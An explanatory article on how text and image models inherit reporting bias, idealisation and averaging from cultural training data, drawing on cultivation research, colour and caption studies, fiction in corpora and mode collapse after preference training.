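# Learning human concepts from media: how AI systems trained on cultural data absorb idealised and distorted pictures of human life

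## What it means to learn about human life from texts and pictures

AI systems that write stories or make pictures learn about families, love and everyday conduct from what people have written, filmed and photographed. If a user types "a happy family" into an image generator, a typical result shows a mother, a father and two children, all smiling, in good light, on a lawn or a clean sofa. A request for a love story typically produces one about two strangers who meet through a small accident, get past a misunderstanding and end up together. Neither output is wrong in itself, since some families look like that and some couples meet like that. Any distortion can be seen only by comparing many outputs with an independent record of how families and couples live.

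Every such system is trained on a corpus, a body of texts or captioned images. As it processes the corpus during pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that the word that actually came next would have received a higher probability. This produces a base model, which continues a text the way texts of that kind usually continue, so it may continue a question with more questions. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training. They give it example answers, have people choose between two answers, or reward outputs that pass a check, and adjust the model accordingly.

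A text-to-image model learns from pictures paired with text and produces a new picture to fit a user's description. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) describes the training data behind the generators then open to the public as massive scrapes of the web, mainly in English, that contain stereotyping, toxic and pornographic material. A model trained on this data can still produce a wholesome picture, such as a family on a lawn.

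### Three distributions and three faults

A distribution is a set of cases together with the share that each kind of case takes up. Take family dinners. There is life as lived, meaning all the dinners that happen. There is life as recorded, the dinners in novels, films, photo albums and forum posts. And there is life as the model produces it, the dinners that come out when users ask for one. Training touches only the record. Between life and the record lies reporting bias, the gap between how often something happens and how often people record it. Between the record and the output lies whatever training and the generator's settings change. The two gaps add up, sign included:

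(model − life) = (record − life) + (model − record)

In an invented example, 30 in 100 real dinners include a quarrel, compared with 10 in 100 in a corpus of family blogs and 2 in 100 in the stories of a model trained on it. The stories understate the real rate by 28 percentage points, of which 20 come from the blogs and 8 from the model. Suppose the model were instead trained on novels, where 60 in 100 dinners include a quarrel because quarrels help drive plots. If training halved that rate, the stories would match the real rate because the two errors cancelled, and comparing only the stories with real life would reveal neither error.

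An output can also go wrong through idealisation, averaging or plain falsehood. Idealisation shows life as more pleasant, orderly or attractive than it is by the chosen standard. Averaging replaces varied cases with the most typical ones.

A model's picture of human life can be idealised, averaged or false, and each can occur without the others. Suppose a user asks for a hundred short descriptions of a family on a weekday evening. One model returns an idealised set, in which nobody is tired and the dishes are always done, although single mothers, grandparents with grandchildren, childless couples and households of seven appear in about the same proportions as in the real population. Another returns an averaged set, in which every family has two parents and two children, with a normal amount of bickering and unpaid bills. No single description in either set is false, because an evening like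 it surely took place somewhere. Falsehood requires a claim, such as that single parents head most American households with children, which is untrue but neither flatters family life nor falls back on the typical case.

### What to compare a picture with

All of these verdicts depend on the standard against which someone compares the output, and different standards give different verdicts on the same picture. Census tables give the share of households that consist of a couple with two children, so they can show that a thousand pictures like the one of four smiling people on the lawn are too narrow a sample, but they don't record whether people smile. Compared with stories that people wrote to the same prompt, the picture would probably seem too untroubled, since writers tend to include some difficulty. An image search for "happy family" may well return much the same four people from a stock-photo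 site, and by that standard the generator's picture has no fault.

*Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) used image search in this way. Its researchers wrote prompts on 160 topics, including family descriptions and life events, generated 16,000 images, and collected 8,000 more from Google Image Search with the same prompts. Human labellers reviewed the generated images, and the researchers compared how often each kind of bias label appeared in the two collections. This design can measure how far a generator departs from what a search engine already offers, but not how far it departs from actual families, because search results are themselves part of the record and the search engine has ranked them.

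The prompt also affects what counts as distortion. If a user types "happy", smiles are hardly a distortion, because the user asked for them. The number of parents, their age, their looks and their lawn are better evidence of distortion, because the user did not specify them.

### Television viewers as an earlier case

Researchers studied whether distorted media shape people's beliefs long before they could study the same effect in machines. George Gerbner, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, led a project that from 1967 coded a week-long sample of American network drama each year. His cultivation theory holds that long exposure to television as a whole, more than to any one programme, moves viewers' picture of the world towards the one on screen. Gerbner and four colleagues describe how they test this in their chapter of Bryant and Zillmann's *Media Effects* (2002).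 They find a subject on which television differs from reality, ask people survey questions about the real world without mentioning television, and compare the answers of heavy and light viewers of similar age, education and income.

In three decades of samples, half or more of television characters took part in some violence each week, whereas FBI figures put victims of criminal violence at under 1% of Americans in a year. Taking part in violence is a broader category than being a victim of it, but not nearly broad enough to explain the gap. Heavy viewers overestimated how many people are affected by violence. They were also more likely to think that old people, whom television drama rarely showed, were declining in number.

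Television's distortions sometimes made life look better rather than worse. Television overstated how common single parents were and also idealised their lives, typically showing them as well-off men with live-in domestic help.

Viewers did not simply copy what they saw. Men outnumbered women on television by three to one in the 1970s and 1980s, yet heavy viewers did not underestimate the number of women in the population, presumably because they met women every day. In most groups, however, heavy viewers scored higher than light viewers on a scale of sexist attitudes. Gerbner and colleagues also report that mistrust differed less by education among heavy viewers than among light viewers. Among people with some college education, 28% of light viewers and 43% of heavy viewers scored high on an index of mistrust, compared with 53% of both light and heavy viewers without college education.

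The correlation between how much television people watch and how often they give the "television answer" is typically about .10, so viewing accounts for about 1% of the variation between people. Later pooled estimates are similar. Gerbner and colleagues reply that the comparison understates the effect, because even light viewers watch several hours a day and share a culture with heavy viewers. They add that small shifts can decide elections. The point about light viewers is fair, but it also means the surveys have no unexposed control group.

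Researchers dispute whether television causes even this much. Jamieson and Romer (2014) review the objections in *Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas*. In Toronto, Doob and Macdonald found that heavy viewing no longer predicted fear once they accounted for crime in people's neighbourhoods. Hughes and Hirsch reanalysed Gerbner's surveys with more demographic controls, and the effect disappeared.

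Jamieson and Romer then tried a different design. They coded 475 hours of popular drama from 1972 to 2010 for violence, removed the long-run trends, and compared the remaining yearly variation with Gallup polls and FBI crime rates. When television violence was above its trend, more Americans said they were afraid to walk alone at night near home. The share who thought local crime had risen did not follow television violence. The series has only 25 usable years, but the result does not fit well with the original theory, in which fear follows from a false belief about the world. Drama may make viewers more afraid without changing how much crime they think there is.

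*Does Television Viewing Cultivate Unrealistic Expectations About Marriage?* (Segrin and Nabi, 2002) is the study usually cited on marriage. Segrin and Nabi asked 285 never-married American students to imagine being married and describe the marriage to a close friend, a task similar to how people now prompt a chatbot. Coders found that 65% of the essays mentioned happiness, 59% mentioned arguments that end well, and 8% mentioned being a good parent.

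The students also filled in scales of idealised expectations, which covered passionate love, complete intimacy and daydreams about weddings. Those who watched more relationship programmes tended to have higher expectations (a standardised coefficient of .47, where 1 would mean that the two rise in step), while those who watched more television overall tended to have slightly lower ones (−.15). The programme category was loose, since it included daytime talk shows along with romantic comedies and soap operas. Segrin and Nabi do not claim that the viewing caused the expectations, and they note that people with romantic ideas may choose romantic programmes. Across cultivation research, total viewing tends to be a stronger predictor than viewing of particular genres, so marriage may be an exception.

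Films seem to have a similarly partial effect, giving viewers an idealised view of marriage without more specific false beliefs about relationships. In *Does Movie Viewing Cultivate Unrealistic Expectations about Love and Marriage?*, Galloway found that a taste for romantic films was associated with daydreaming about marriage and planning to marry, but frequent viewers did not endorse the beliefs that partners should read each other's minds, have perfect sex or never disagree.

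Evidence from Brazil is closer to an experiment, because the Globo network, which made nearly all of the country's soap operas, reached different areas in different years. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, examined 115 of these serials and found that 72% of the leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one, whereas Brazilian women in 1970 were having nearly six on average. Where Globo's signal arrived, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by about 6% of its average level. Births did not fall before the signal came, and a rival network that relied on imported shows had no significant effect. Globo had no detectable effect on births among women under 25. These findings are about behaviour, so any effect on beliefs has to be inferred, but they are much harder than the survey results to explain by differences in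 who chooses to watch what.

### Predicting hugs and handshakes from television

Viewers can check what they see on screen against their own families and neighbours, but a machine that learns only from recordings cannot. A group at MIT presented an early system of this kind in 2016. Vondrick, Pirsiavash and Torralba (2015) downloaded more than 600 hours of unlabelled popular television from YouTube for *Anticipating Visual Representations from Unlabeled Video*. The shows included *The Office* and *Desperate Housewives*, according to MIT News' *Teaching machines to predict the future*. From a single frame, the system predicted the representation of the frame one second later, which is the list of numbers that an image-recognition network computes from a picture. A classifier trained on a small set of labelled clips then classified the prediction as a hug, kiss, handshake or high five.

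| Predictor | Correct, one second ahead |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0% |
| Best baseline without the video training | 36.2% |
| System with one prediction per frame | 40.0% |
| System with three predictions per frame | 43.3% |
| Same, with sports and tutorial videos in place of television | 43.6% |
| One human volunteer, on average | 71.7% |
| Majority vote of 12 volunteers | 85.8% |

Vondrick and colleagues trained three networks side by side and let each specialise in a different outcome, to avoid averaging the outcomes together. Training minimised the squared distance between the predicted and the actual representation. If a scene leads to a handshake (representation *a*) half the time and to a high five (*b*) the other half, the single prediction *g* that minimises ½‖*g* − *a*‖² + ½‖*g* − *b*‖² is (*a* + *b*)/2, a blend that may correspond to no gesture anyone makes. This is a more literal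 kind of averaging than returning the most typical case, which does occur. The gain from using three networks, from 40.0% to 43.3%, is smaller than the spread between test runs (nearly five points), so the mathematical argument for them is stronger than the experimental evidence.

Sports and tutorial videos worked as well as television, which suggests that the system had learned how bodies move more than how sitcom characters behave. But in both versions, the labelled clips that taught the classifier its four actions came from television, as did the test clips. The score therefore measures how well the system anticipates people on television, and it would stay the same if real people greeted each other quite differently. Philosophers dispute whether such a system knows what a kiss is, but in any case it could predict only those four actions, so it could not predict that two people would nod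 and walk on.

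## What people write down and photograph, and what they leave out

People seldom write about or photograph a nod between passers-by, an ordinary commute or an ordinary evening at home. A model learns from what people decided, usually without much thought, was worth recording. This selection causes reporting bias, and a short formula shows how large the bias can get.

Suppose events of kind *i* make up a share *p*ᵢ of everything that happens, and people record a fraction *r*ᵢ of them. Their share of the record is then

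*s*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / (*p*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*r*₂ + …)

where the sum runs over all kinds of event. If every kind had the same recording rate, the rates would cancel and the record would match life, even if people recorded only one event in a million. The record goes wrong when the rates differ.

A hypothetical family spends 1,000 evenings at home and quarrels on 10 of them. They write about 0.1% of the quiet evenings and 20% of the quarrels, perhaps in messages to friends or posts on an advice forum. They photograph 5% of the quiet evenings and almost none of the quarrels.

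| | Quiet evenings | Evenings with a quarrel | Quarrels as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| Written record | 0.1% of 990 = 0.99 | 20% of 10 = 2 | 67% |
| Photo album | 5% of 990 = 49.5 | 0.1% of 10 = 0.01 | 0.02% |

Someone who read only the family's writing would think it quarrelled two evenings out of three, and someone who saw only its album would think it almost never did, even though every entry in both is accurate. Developers of image generators may add another selection by filtering the training photographs for visual appeal.

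The distortion depends only on the ratio between the recording rates. Writing multiplies the true odds of a quarrel (10 to 990) by 200, and the album divides them by 50. Collecting the same kind of data from a million such families would still leave the written share at 67%. Pooling the two records lowers the share to about 4%, much nearer the true 1%, but only because the album happens to contribute more entries. Correcting the share requires knowing the recording rates, which aren't in the corpus.

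### Murders, hugs and spleens

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme tried to show how large the bias is. They used phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006. Nobody knows the real-world frequency of most events, so they compared the counts with frequencies that were obvious or that others had measured.

Nearly everyone has both eyes and a spleen, but phrases such as "her eyes" occurred about 18.5 million times, while the corresponding phrases for the spleen occurred 47,216 times. This roughly 390-fold difference comes entirely from what people choose to mention.

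The crash counts came from American transport statistics for 2006, which listed 4.3 million car crashes, about 101,000 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes. Dividing mentions by crashes gives about 0.4 mentions per car crash, 2.7 per motorcycle crash and 7,300 per plane crash. This is a crude estimate of the recording rates, because the text also mentions crashes from other years, other countries and films. But the rate for planes is about 18,000 times the rate for cars, so even a large error would not change which is higher.

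In Gordon and Van Durme's best-known comparison of actions, "murdered" occurred 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. The contrast with breathing is weaker than it looks, because they also report results from Knext, a program that parses sentences and extracts general claims such as "a person may hug a person". Knext found breathing more than twice as often as murder, partly because it discards any murder without a stated victim. It still found murder more often than hugging, but by a factor of only 1.5, compared with 4.7 in the phrase counts.

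Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to two habits. First, speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, which the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity. People say "a man with one leg" but not "a man with two legs". Second, people talk about what they care about. A report on a forest fire gives the number of homes lost but doesn't mention the chipmunks, and people don't mention a scratch on someone's arm even if it is unusual. How often writers mention things also varies by genre, so sports pages and celebrity magazines each have their own bias.

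Ordinary facts get into text indirectly. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that they normally sleep every day. A system that counts which words stand next to each other will miss these implications, but one that can use whole sentences might catch them. So it is unclear how much of a corpus's bias a model has to inherit.

### Pleasant words and bad news

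The vocabulary of ordinary text leans positive, although the murder counts might suggest that text makes life look grim. Dodds and colleagues (2015) had people rate the happiness of about 100,000 common words from 24 collections of text in ten languages, and pleasant words outnumbered unpleasant ones in every collection.

These findings are compatible because Dodds and colleagues measured the tone of words, while Gordon and Van Durme counted events. A news report of a murder may well contain positive words such as "mother", "home" and "friends". A corpus can therefore use mostly positive words and still greatly overrepresent murder, and measuring its overall tone won't show whether it overrepresents or underrepresents family quarrels.

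People also over-report some happy events. In Gordon and Van Durme's counts, "won the race" is more than six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners. People write about winning an Academy Award three times as often as about being nominated for one. But "was late" is 15 times as common as "was on time". People want to hear about both victories and murders. Writers mostly leave out the events in between, such as arriving on time or finishing fourth.

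### Colour as a test case

Nobody has counted how often people hug, so it is hard to say exactly how wrong a model is about hugs. The colours of everyday objects are easier to check. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) note that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books, although most people agree that bananas are typically yellow.

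Paik and colleagues first tried to find the actual colours of things by searching for images, but gave this up because lighting varies and pixel values don't match colour words well. Instead they gave crowdworkers the names of 521 common objects and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how often each object comes in each of the 11 basic colours of English. They rescaled the ratings for each object to add up to 1, then averaged them across workers. Every batch included spinach as a check, and they rejected the batch if green made up half or less of the worker's total rating for spinach.

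Strictly speaking, this measures what people believe about colour. The rating scale probably also gives rare colours too much weight, since lemons come out as only 73% yellow. But the measure seems a sensible standard for an object's most typical colour.

Paik and colleagues sorted the objects into 198 with one typical colour (carrots), 208 with a few (apples) and 115 that can be almost any colour (shirts). If people leave out what a listener would assume anyway, they should mention colour least often for the first group. In the books, a colour word accompanied about 6% of mentions of single-colour objects, 10% for objects with a few colours and 20% for the rest. For single-colour objects, the colour mentioned most often in the books was the right one only 44% of the time. The language models of the period did no better, and their answers correlated more closely with the skewed text than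 with the human ratings. Models trained on both pictures and text still had the problem, but to a lesser degree.

Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, extended the tests to shape, material and size. They also compared photograph labels and Wikipedia with the human colour ratings. For objects with one typical colour, the labels gave the right colour 80% of the time and Wikipedia 36%, presumably because a camera captures an object's colour whether or not anyone finds it remarkable.

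But photographs have biases too. The mice in the labelled photographs were typically computer mice, so the typical colour was black. In Wikipedia, the most common colour for a penguin was blue because of an article on a species called the blue penguin.

Zhang and colleagues found that larger models did no better and concluded that data was the key factor, but they tested only small models. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) repeated the colour test on much larger ones, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. They gave each model an unfinished sentence, such as "It is known that most bananas have the color", and compared the probabilities of the 11 colour words as the next word. In some runs they put five solved examples before the sentence.

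| Source of the answer | Right colour, all objects | Right colour, single-colour objects |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts from Google's books | 36.3% | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa, the best of the small models | 37.6% | 42.9% |
| Largest PaLM, no examples | 42.6% | 53.0% |
| Largest GPT-3, no examples | 55.5% | 71.2% |
| Largest PaLM, five examples | 64.9% | 80.8% |
| Largest GPT-3, five examples | 63.1% | 82.3% |

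If anything, the comparison is unfair to the large models, because the small models' figures use the best of ten phrasings for each object. Liu and colleagues conclude that scale lets models overcome a basic kind of reporting bias, and the larger models did do better within the GPT-3 and PaLM families.

The solved examples mattered too, perhaps nearly as much. Without them, the largest PaLM's answers correlated more strongly with the counts from books (.66) than with people's ratings (.46). With five examples, the correlation was .60 with the book counts and .66 with people's ratings. Five examples can hardly have taught PaLM the colours of hundreds of other objects, so it must already have been able to give the right answers, and the examples seem to have shown it what kind of answer was wanted. A model may therefore give a skewed picture by default even when a different prompt would produce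 a more accurate one.

It isn't clear how PaLM and GPT-3 got the colours right. Liu and colleagues point out that they counted only colour words that appeared next to the object's name, and that they searched Google Books rather than the models' training text. The models may have learned typical colours from longer passages, or from the way people use words like "most".

GPT-3 and PaLM are long out of date, and researchers have since turned to omitted information that is harder for models to learn. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) sets colour aside as comparatively easy, because black looks much the same on a shoe and on a horse. The concept "before" is harder to learn because the moment before a game looks nothing like the moment before an exam.

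### What captions leave out

Kamath and colleagues studied four things people tend to leave out when they describe a picture: where objects are in relation to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what happens before or after. Someone who posts a photo of a dog and a cat has no reason to add that there are no parrots in it.

Researchers searched LAION, a collection of about two billion web images with captions, for relevant keywords and checked samples by hand. They estimate that 0.1% of the captions describe a spatial relation, 0.1% contain a negation, 0.2% place the scene in time and 1.7% give a count. By comparison, 3.2% contain the word "black".

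They then tested OpenCLIP, a family of models trained on LAION to score how well a caption fits a picture. In choosing whether one household object was on, under, left of or right of another, the versions trained on English captions were right 26% to 31% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. On negation, these versions did worse than guessing, at 12% to 13%, because the word "not" had little effect on their scores. For example, "a car that is not red" can score well for a photo of a red car.

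Across 32 versions, more training data and larger models made no difference to the spatial and temporal tests and hardly any to negation. They did help with counting, which was rare in the captions but less so than the other three. The formula would predict this, because a larger sample of captions has the same recording rates as a small one. The negation result also bears on how models learn about home life, because a quiet evening is defined largely by what doesn't happen, and captions seldom mention that.

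The conclusion about scale is less certain for other kinds of model. Other researchers have argued that OpenCLIP's training method may be part of the problem. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, answered 98% of the spatial questions and 97% of the temporal ones correctly, but only 65% of those on negation. OpenAI has not published o1's training data, so outsiders can't tell whether the high scores came from scale or from deliberately collected examples.

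An experiment by Kamath and colleagues gives better evidence that the omissions come from habit. They asked people to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from a standard caption collection, 2 captions contained a negation and 2 referred to time. When the instructions explicitly asked for negations and references to time, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. When longer captions were required, people added more of what they already tended to mention, but not what they usually left out. How often people record something therefore depends heavily on what they think they are being asked.

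The researchers also trained an existing model further on data with many more counting examples. Its score on the counting test rose from 50% to 54%, compared with 51% for a version given the same amount of ordinary data. The gain is small, but it suggests that the mix of data has an effect separate from the amount.

### Likely and unlikely events

Family life consists more of events than of colours and positions, and text might be a better or worse guide to events than to colours and positions. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested this with pairs of sentences that contain the same words in a different order. Some pairs contrast a possible event with an impossible one, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In others, both events are possible but one is less likely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and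 "The boy tutored the nanny".

Kauf and colleagues scored each sentence by summing the log probabilities a base model gave its words, and counted a pair as correct if the plausible sentence scored higher. The revised version of their study covers five models, from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023). The models got 93% to 98% of pairs right when the other sentence was impossible, and 74% to 84% when it was only unlikely. The plausible sentence had the higher average human rating in 100% of the first group and 95% of the second.

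Part of this gap exists because the unlikely pairs are harder. People also rated the two sentences in these pairs closer together, but the models fell much further behind people on them. Larger models did better, but the largest, with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), still got about one in six wrong. Kauf and colleagues left out post-trained models and closed models such as GPT-3, so the results don't show how today's assistants would do.

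Reporting bias may explain some of the difference. Hardly anyone writes about laptops buying teachers, so even a distorted record is a good guide to what is possible. It is a poorer guide to what is likely, because unusual events, such as a boy tutoring his nanny, make better stories than ordinary ones. Most of the important questions about family life, such as how often couples quarrel or who cooks dinner, are about what is likely.

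### Novels in the training data

Fiction is selective too, and almost never describes an evening on which nothing happens. It made up a large part of the training data for the first modern language models. OpenAI trained its first GPT model on BookCorpus, a collection of free books from the self-publishing site Smashwords, and Google trained BERT on the same collection together with Wikipedia.

Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, examined the contents of BookCorpus. Romance made up 26.1% of the files, compared with 16.0% of the books listed on Smashwords in 2021. Fantasy was second at 13.6%, and vampires had their own category with 600 files. They mention one romance whose tags on Smashwords include "alpha male" and "submissive female".

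These percentages are approximate. The 11,038 files contained only 7,185 different books, since many appeared more than once, often under several genres. Smashwords also hides adult erotica from its listings by default, so the comparison leaves out a good part of the site. For a model, though, the duplicates are part of the bias, because a second copy of a novel has the same effect as a higher recording rate for everything in it.

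A small share of writers probably wrote much of the text as well. In the free books on Smashwords in 2021, the most prolific 10% of authors had written 59% of the words.

Alex Reisner, writing in *The Atlantic*, found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction (cited in Roland and So, 2026, *Generative AI & Fictionality*). Those books were only part of the training corpus. Developers of the leading models mostly don't disclose what they train on, so nobody outside these companies knows how much fiction newer models train on.

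Roland and So trained two copies of BERT on two billion words each to find out what novels add to a model. They used only Wikipedia for one copy, and 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia plus 500 million words of novels from Smashwords for the other. They then hid words in passages from outside both training sets and compared the models' predictions.

On Wikipedia articles, the model trained partly on novels did slightly worse overall, guessing 63% of the hidden words correctly, compared with 65% for the other model. But it did better on a couple of dozen words, including "you", "her", "him", "know", "want", "could" and "eyes". It was especially bad at some proper names, such as "Michelle". On novels, it guessed 66% correctly, compared with 54%. Roland and So put the gain at about one bit per word, roughly equivalent to halving the number of plausible candidates for each blank.

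They also had each model generate sentences and read fifty of them. The Wikipedia model produced statements about elections, chart positions and birds' nests. About half of the other model's sentences contained dialogue, and another quarter described what a character was thinking or doing.

Finally, they looked for the passages in unseen novels where training on fiction had helped most, and took the top passage from each of fifty authors. Every passage had more than one character, nearly all included at least one man and one woman, and nearly all came from a turning point in the plot. In one, a woman in a hospital bed sees a man clench his jaw and infers that he wants to argue. If these passages are typical, a model trained on fiction learns how men and women treat each other largely from moments of crisis. The passages don't show whether the model keeps these fictional moments separate from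 factual accounts.

The evidence for that last step is thin. Roland and So define turning points broadly enough to include sex scenes, fights, first meetings and the discovery of a clue. They report no comparison with random passages from the same novels, many of which probably also have two people talking. BERT is also a small model by current standards. They compared novels only with an encyclopedia, which has little dialogue and rarely addresses anyone as "you", so some of the effects they attribute to fiction might come from any informal writing about people. Training a third copy of the model on letters or forum posts would help separate the effects of fiction from those of informal writing.

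## How language models come to tell the most typical story

A corpus of novels and web pages contains many kinds of love story, but an assistant trained on it tends to tell the same few. Most of this narrowing comes after next-word training, some from the settings that programs use to pick each word and more from post-training. Next-word training probably isn't the main cause, because it rewards a model for matching the variety in its corpus.

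Suppose that after a certain opening, 50% of the love stories in a corpus end with the couple parting, 30% with a wedding and 20% with nothing settled. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever came next. If the corpus contains ending *i* at a rate *p*ᵢ and the model gives it a probability *q*ᵢ, the average penalty is

−(*p*₁ log *q*₁ + *p*₂ log *q*₂ + *p*₃ log *q*₃)

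which is smallest when every *q*ᵢ equals *p*ᵢ. With logarithms to base 2, a model that predicts 50, 30 and 20% has an average penalty of 1.49. One that exaggerates the commonest ending, and predicts 78, 17 and 5%, has a penalty of 1.81. A model that ruled out weddings altogether would get an infinite penalty at the first wedding.

A next-word model can give each of the three endings its own probability, whereas the MIT system that predicted hugs and handshakes tended to blend possible futures. Real base models only approximate their corpus, but nothing in this stage favours a story for being typical.

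### Picking each word

A model outputs a set of probabilities, and a separate program draws each word from them. Most of these programs have a temperature setting, *T*, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the share of stories that end in parting would rise from 50% to 66%, and the share that end with nothing settled would fall from 20% to 11%. Close to 0, the program nearly always picks the most likely word.

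Another setting, top-p, leaves out unlikely words. At 0.95, the program keeps only the most likely words, which together make up 95% of the probability. Programs apply both settings to single words rather than whole endings, so the effect on endings would differ from these figures, but low settings still favour likely text.

Sampling settings explain only part of the sameness. Even with the same settings, an assistant's answers are usually much less varied than those of the base model it was built on. This loss of variety, in which a few outputs take up most of the model's probability, is known as mode collapse. In *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), repeated requests for a story about a bear produced an old bear ambling through a forest each time, and repeated requests for the name of an American state mostly produced California and Texas.

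### Raters who like familiar text

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the people who rate answers. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and to think it truer. Zhang and colleagues use the term "typicality bias" for a preference for the more familiar of two equally good answers. If raters have this bias, preference training will make a model's output less varied than the text it learned from.

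Their argument starts with a reward function, *r*(*x*, *y*), which scores an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. Developers fit it to raters' choices so that the answers people preferred get higher scores. Zhang and colleagues assume that it has this form:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*_true(*x*, *y*) + α log π_ref(*y* | *x*) + ε(*x*)

Here *r*_true is the answer's actual quality, and π_ref(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a reference model, such as the base model, gives to the answer, used as a measure of how typical the text is. The weight α is how much raters care about typicality, and ε is noise.

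Developers then adjust the model to raise its average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The size of the penalty is β times a standard measure of the distance between the two models' probabilities. For this trade-off the best possible model, π*, has a known formula:

π*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_ref(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Putting the first equation into the second turns the typicality bonus into an extra power of π_ref, because exp((α/β) log π_ref) is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. The noise term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it disappears in the rescaling. This leaves

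π*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_ref(*y* | *x*)^(1 + α/β) · exp(*r*_true(*x*, *y*)/β)

Without typicality bias the power is 1, and equally good answers keep the shares they had in the reference model. Any positive α makes the power greater than 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones. If α is twice β, the power is 3. The three endings then get weights of 0.5³ = 0.125, 0.3³ = 0.027 and 0.2³ = 0.008, which come to about 78, 17 and 5% after rescaling. Sampling from the reference model at a temperature of one third would give the same three shares, but typicality bias changes the model itself.

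Higher quality can outweigh the bias, but only if the difference is large. For the unsettled ending to become as likely as the parting, its quality score would have to be 0.92β higher without the bias and 2.75β higher with it.

The quality term alone can also cause mode collapse. Suppose raters don't favour familiarity but score wedding endings 2β higher than the others. If β is small, this is only a slight preference.

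| Ending | Reference model | Raters favour familiar text (power 3) | Raters favour weddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The couple part | 50% | 78% | 17% |
| They marry | 30% | 17% | 76% |
| Nothing is settled | 20% | 5% | 7% |

With either set of raters, the model ends up telling mostly one story. In the first case it tells the typical story, which here is sad, so the result is averaging without idealisation. In the second it tells a happy story that was never the most common in the corpus. Someone who saw only the finished model could not tell which kind of preference had shaped it.

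Zhang and colleagues tested whether real raters have a typicality bias, using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the answer that a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimated α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

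This is good evidence that raters like probable text, but weaker evidence that they like it *because* it is familiar. Two correct answers can differ in how clear or complete they are, and clear writing may also be more probable. Dividing 0.57 by a developer's β also doesn't give the power for a real assistant, because the test used the average log probability per word fragment and the formula uses the total for the whole answer, so the power of 3 is only an illustration. HelpSteer's correctness ratings also don't fit fiction very well, although Zhang and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger there, since many different stories can be equally good and typicality then decides which one raters prefer.

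A model still retains less typical stories after mode collapse. Asking for several answers with their probabilities brings some of them back, though *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that just asking for a list works about as well. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proposes further training as a remedy.

### Data or method

Preference training is only one stage of post-training. To find out which stage variety disappears in, researchers need copies of the same model from before and after each one, and most developers don't release them. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, releases them for its OLMo models, along with the training data.

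*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) separates the effect of the training method from that of the data by comparing versions of a small OLMo 3 model with 7 billion parameters. Two of them, Think and Instruct, went through the same three training stages with different data. Think's example answers were 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. A third group, RL-Zero, skipped the example and preference stages and was trained on rewards directly from the base model.

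For each prompt in 15 kinds of task, the researchers generated 16 answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning on average. The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored.

| | Example answers | Preferences | Rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (skipped) | (skipped) | −7% | 93% |

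Training on example answers uses the same next-word objective as pretraining, so a model trained on answers from two sources comes to match their narrow range. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that by the time preference training began, Think had little variety left to lose, while Instruct still had some. The data therefore made a large difference to when variety was lost.

It made hardly any difference to the final result, since both models ended up with about a third of the original variety. According to the paper's abstract, the composition of the data determines the collapse. The more careful claim in its discussion is that data affects when and how sharply variety falls, but not how low it ends up. The table fits the second claim better. The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the developers trained Instruct's first stage on top of Think's. Instruct therefore started from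 a model that had already lost most of its variety, and the wider examples recovered about 40% of that loss on a typical task.

Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. In mathematics, part of the base model's variety consisted of wrong answers, which Karouzos and colleagues measured by comparing only the correct ones. Stories can't be checked this way. When the researchers asked for fiction, the base model's 16 answers amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories, by a measure that counts near-duplicates as one, and Think's and Instruct's to about 2.6. But a language model judge preferred the assistants' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety in its stories, and the judge did not prefer them to the base model's.

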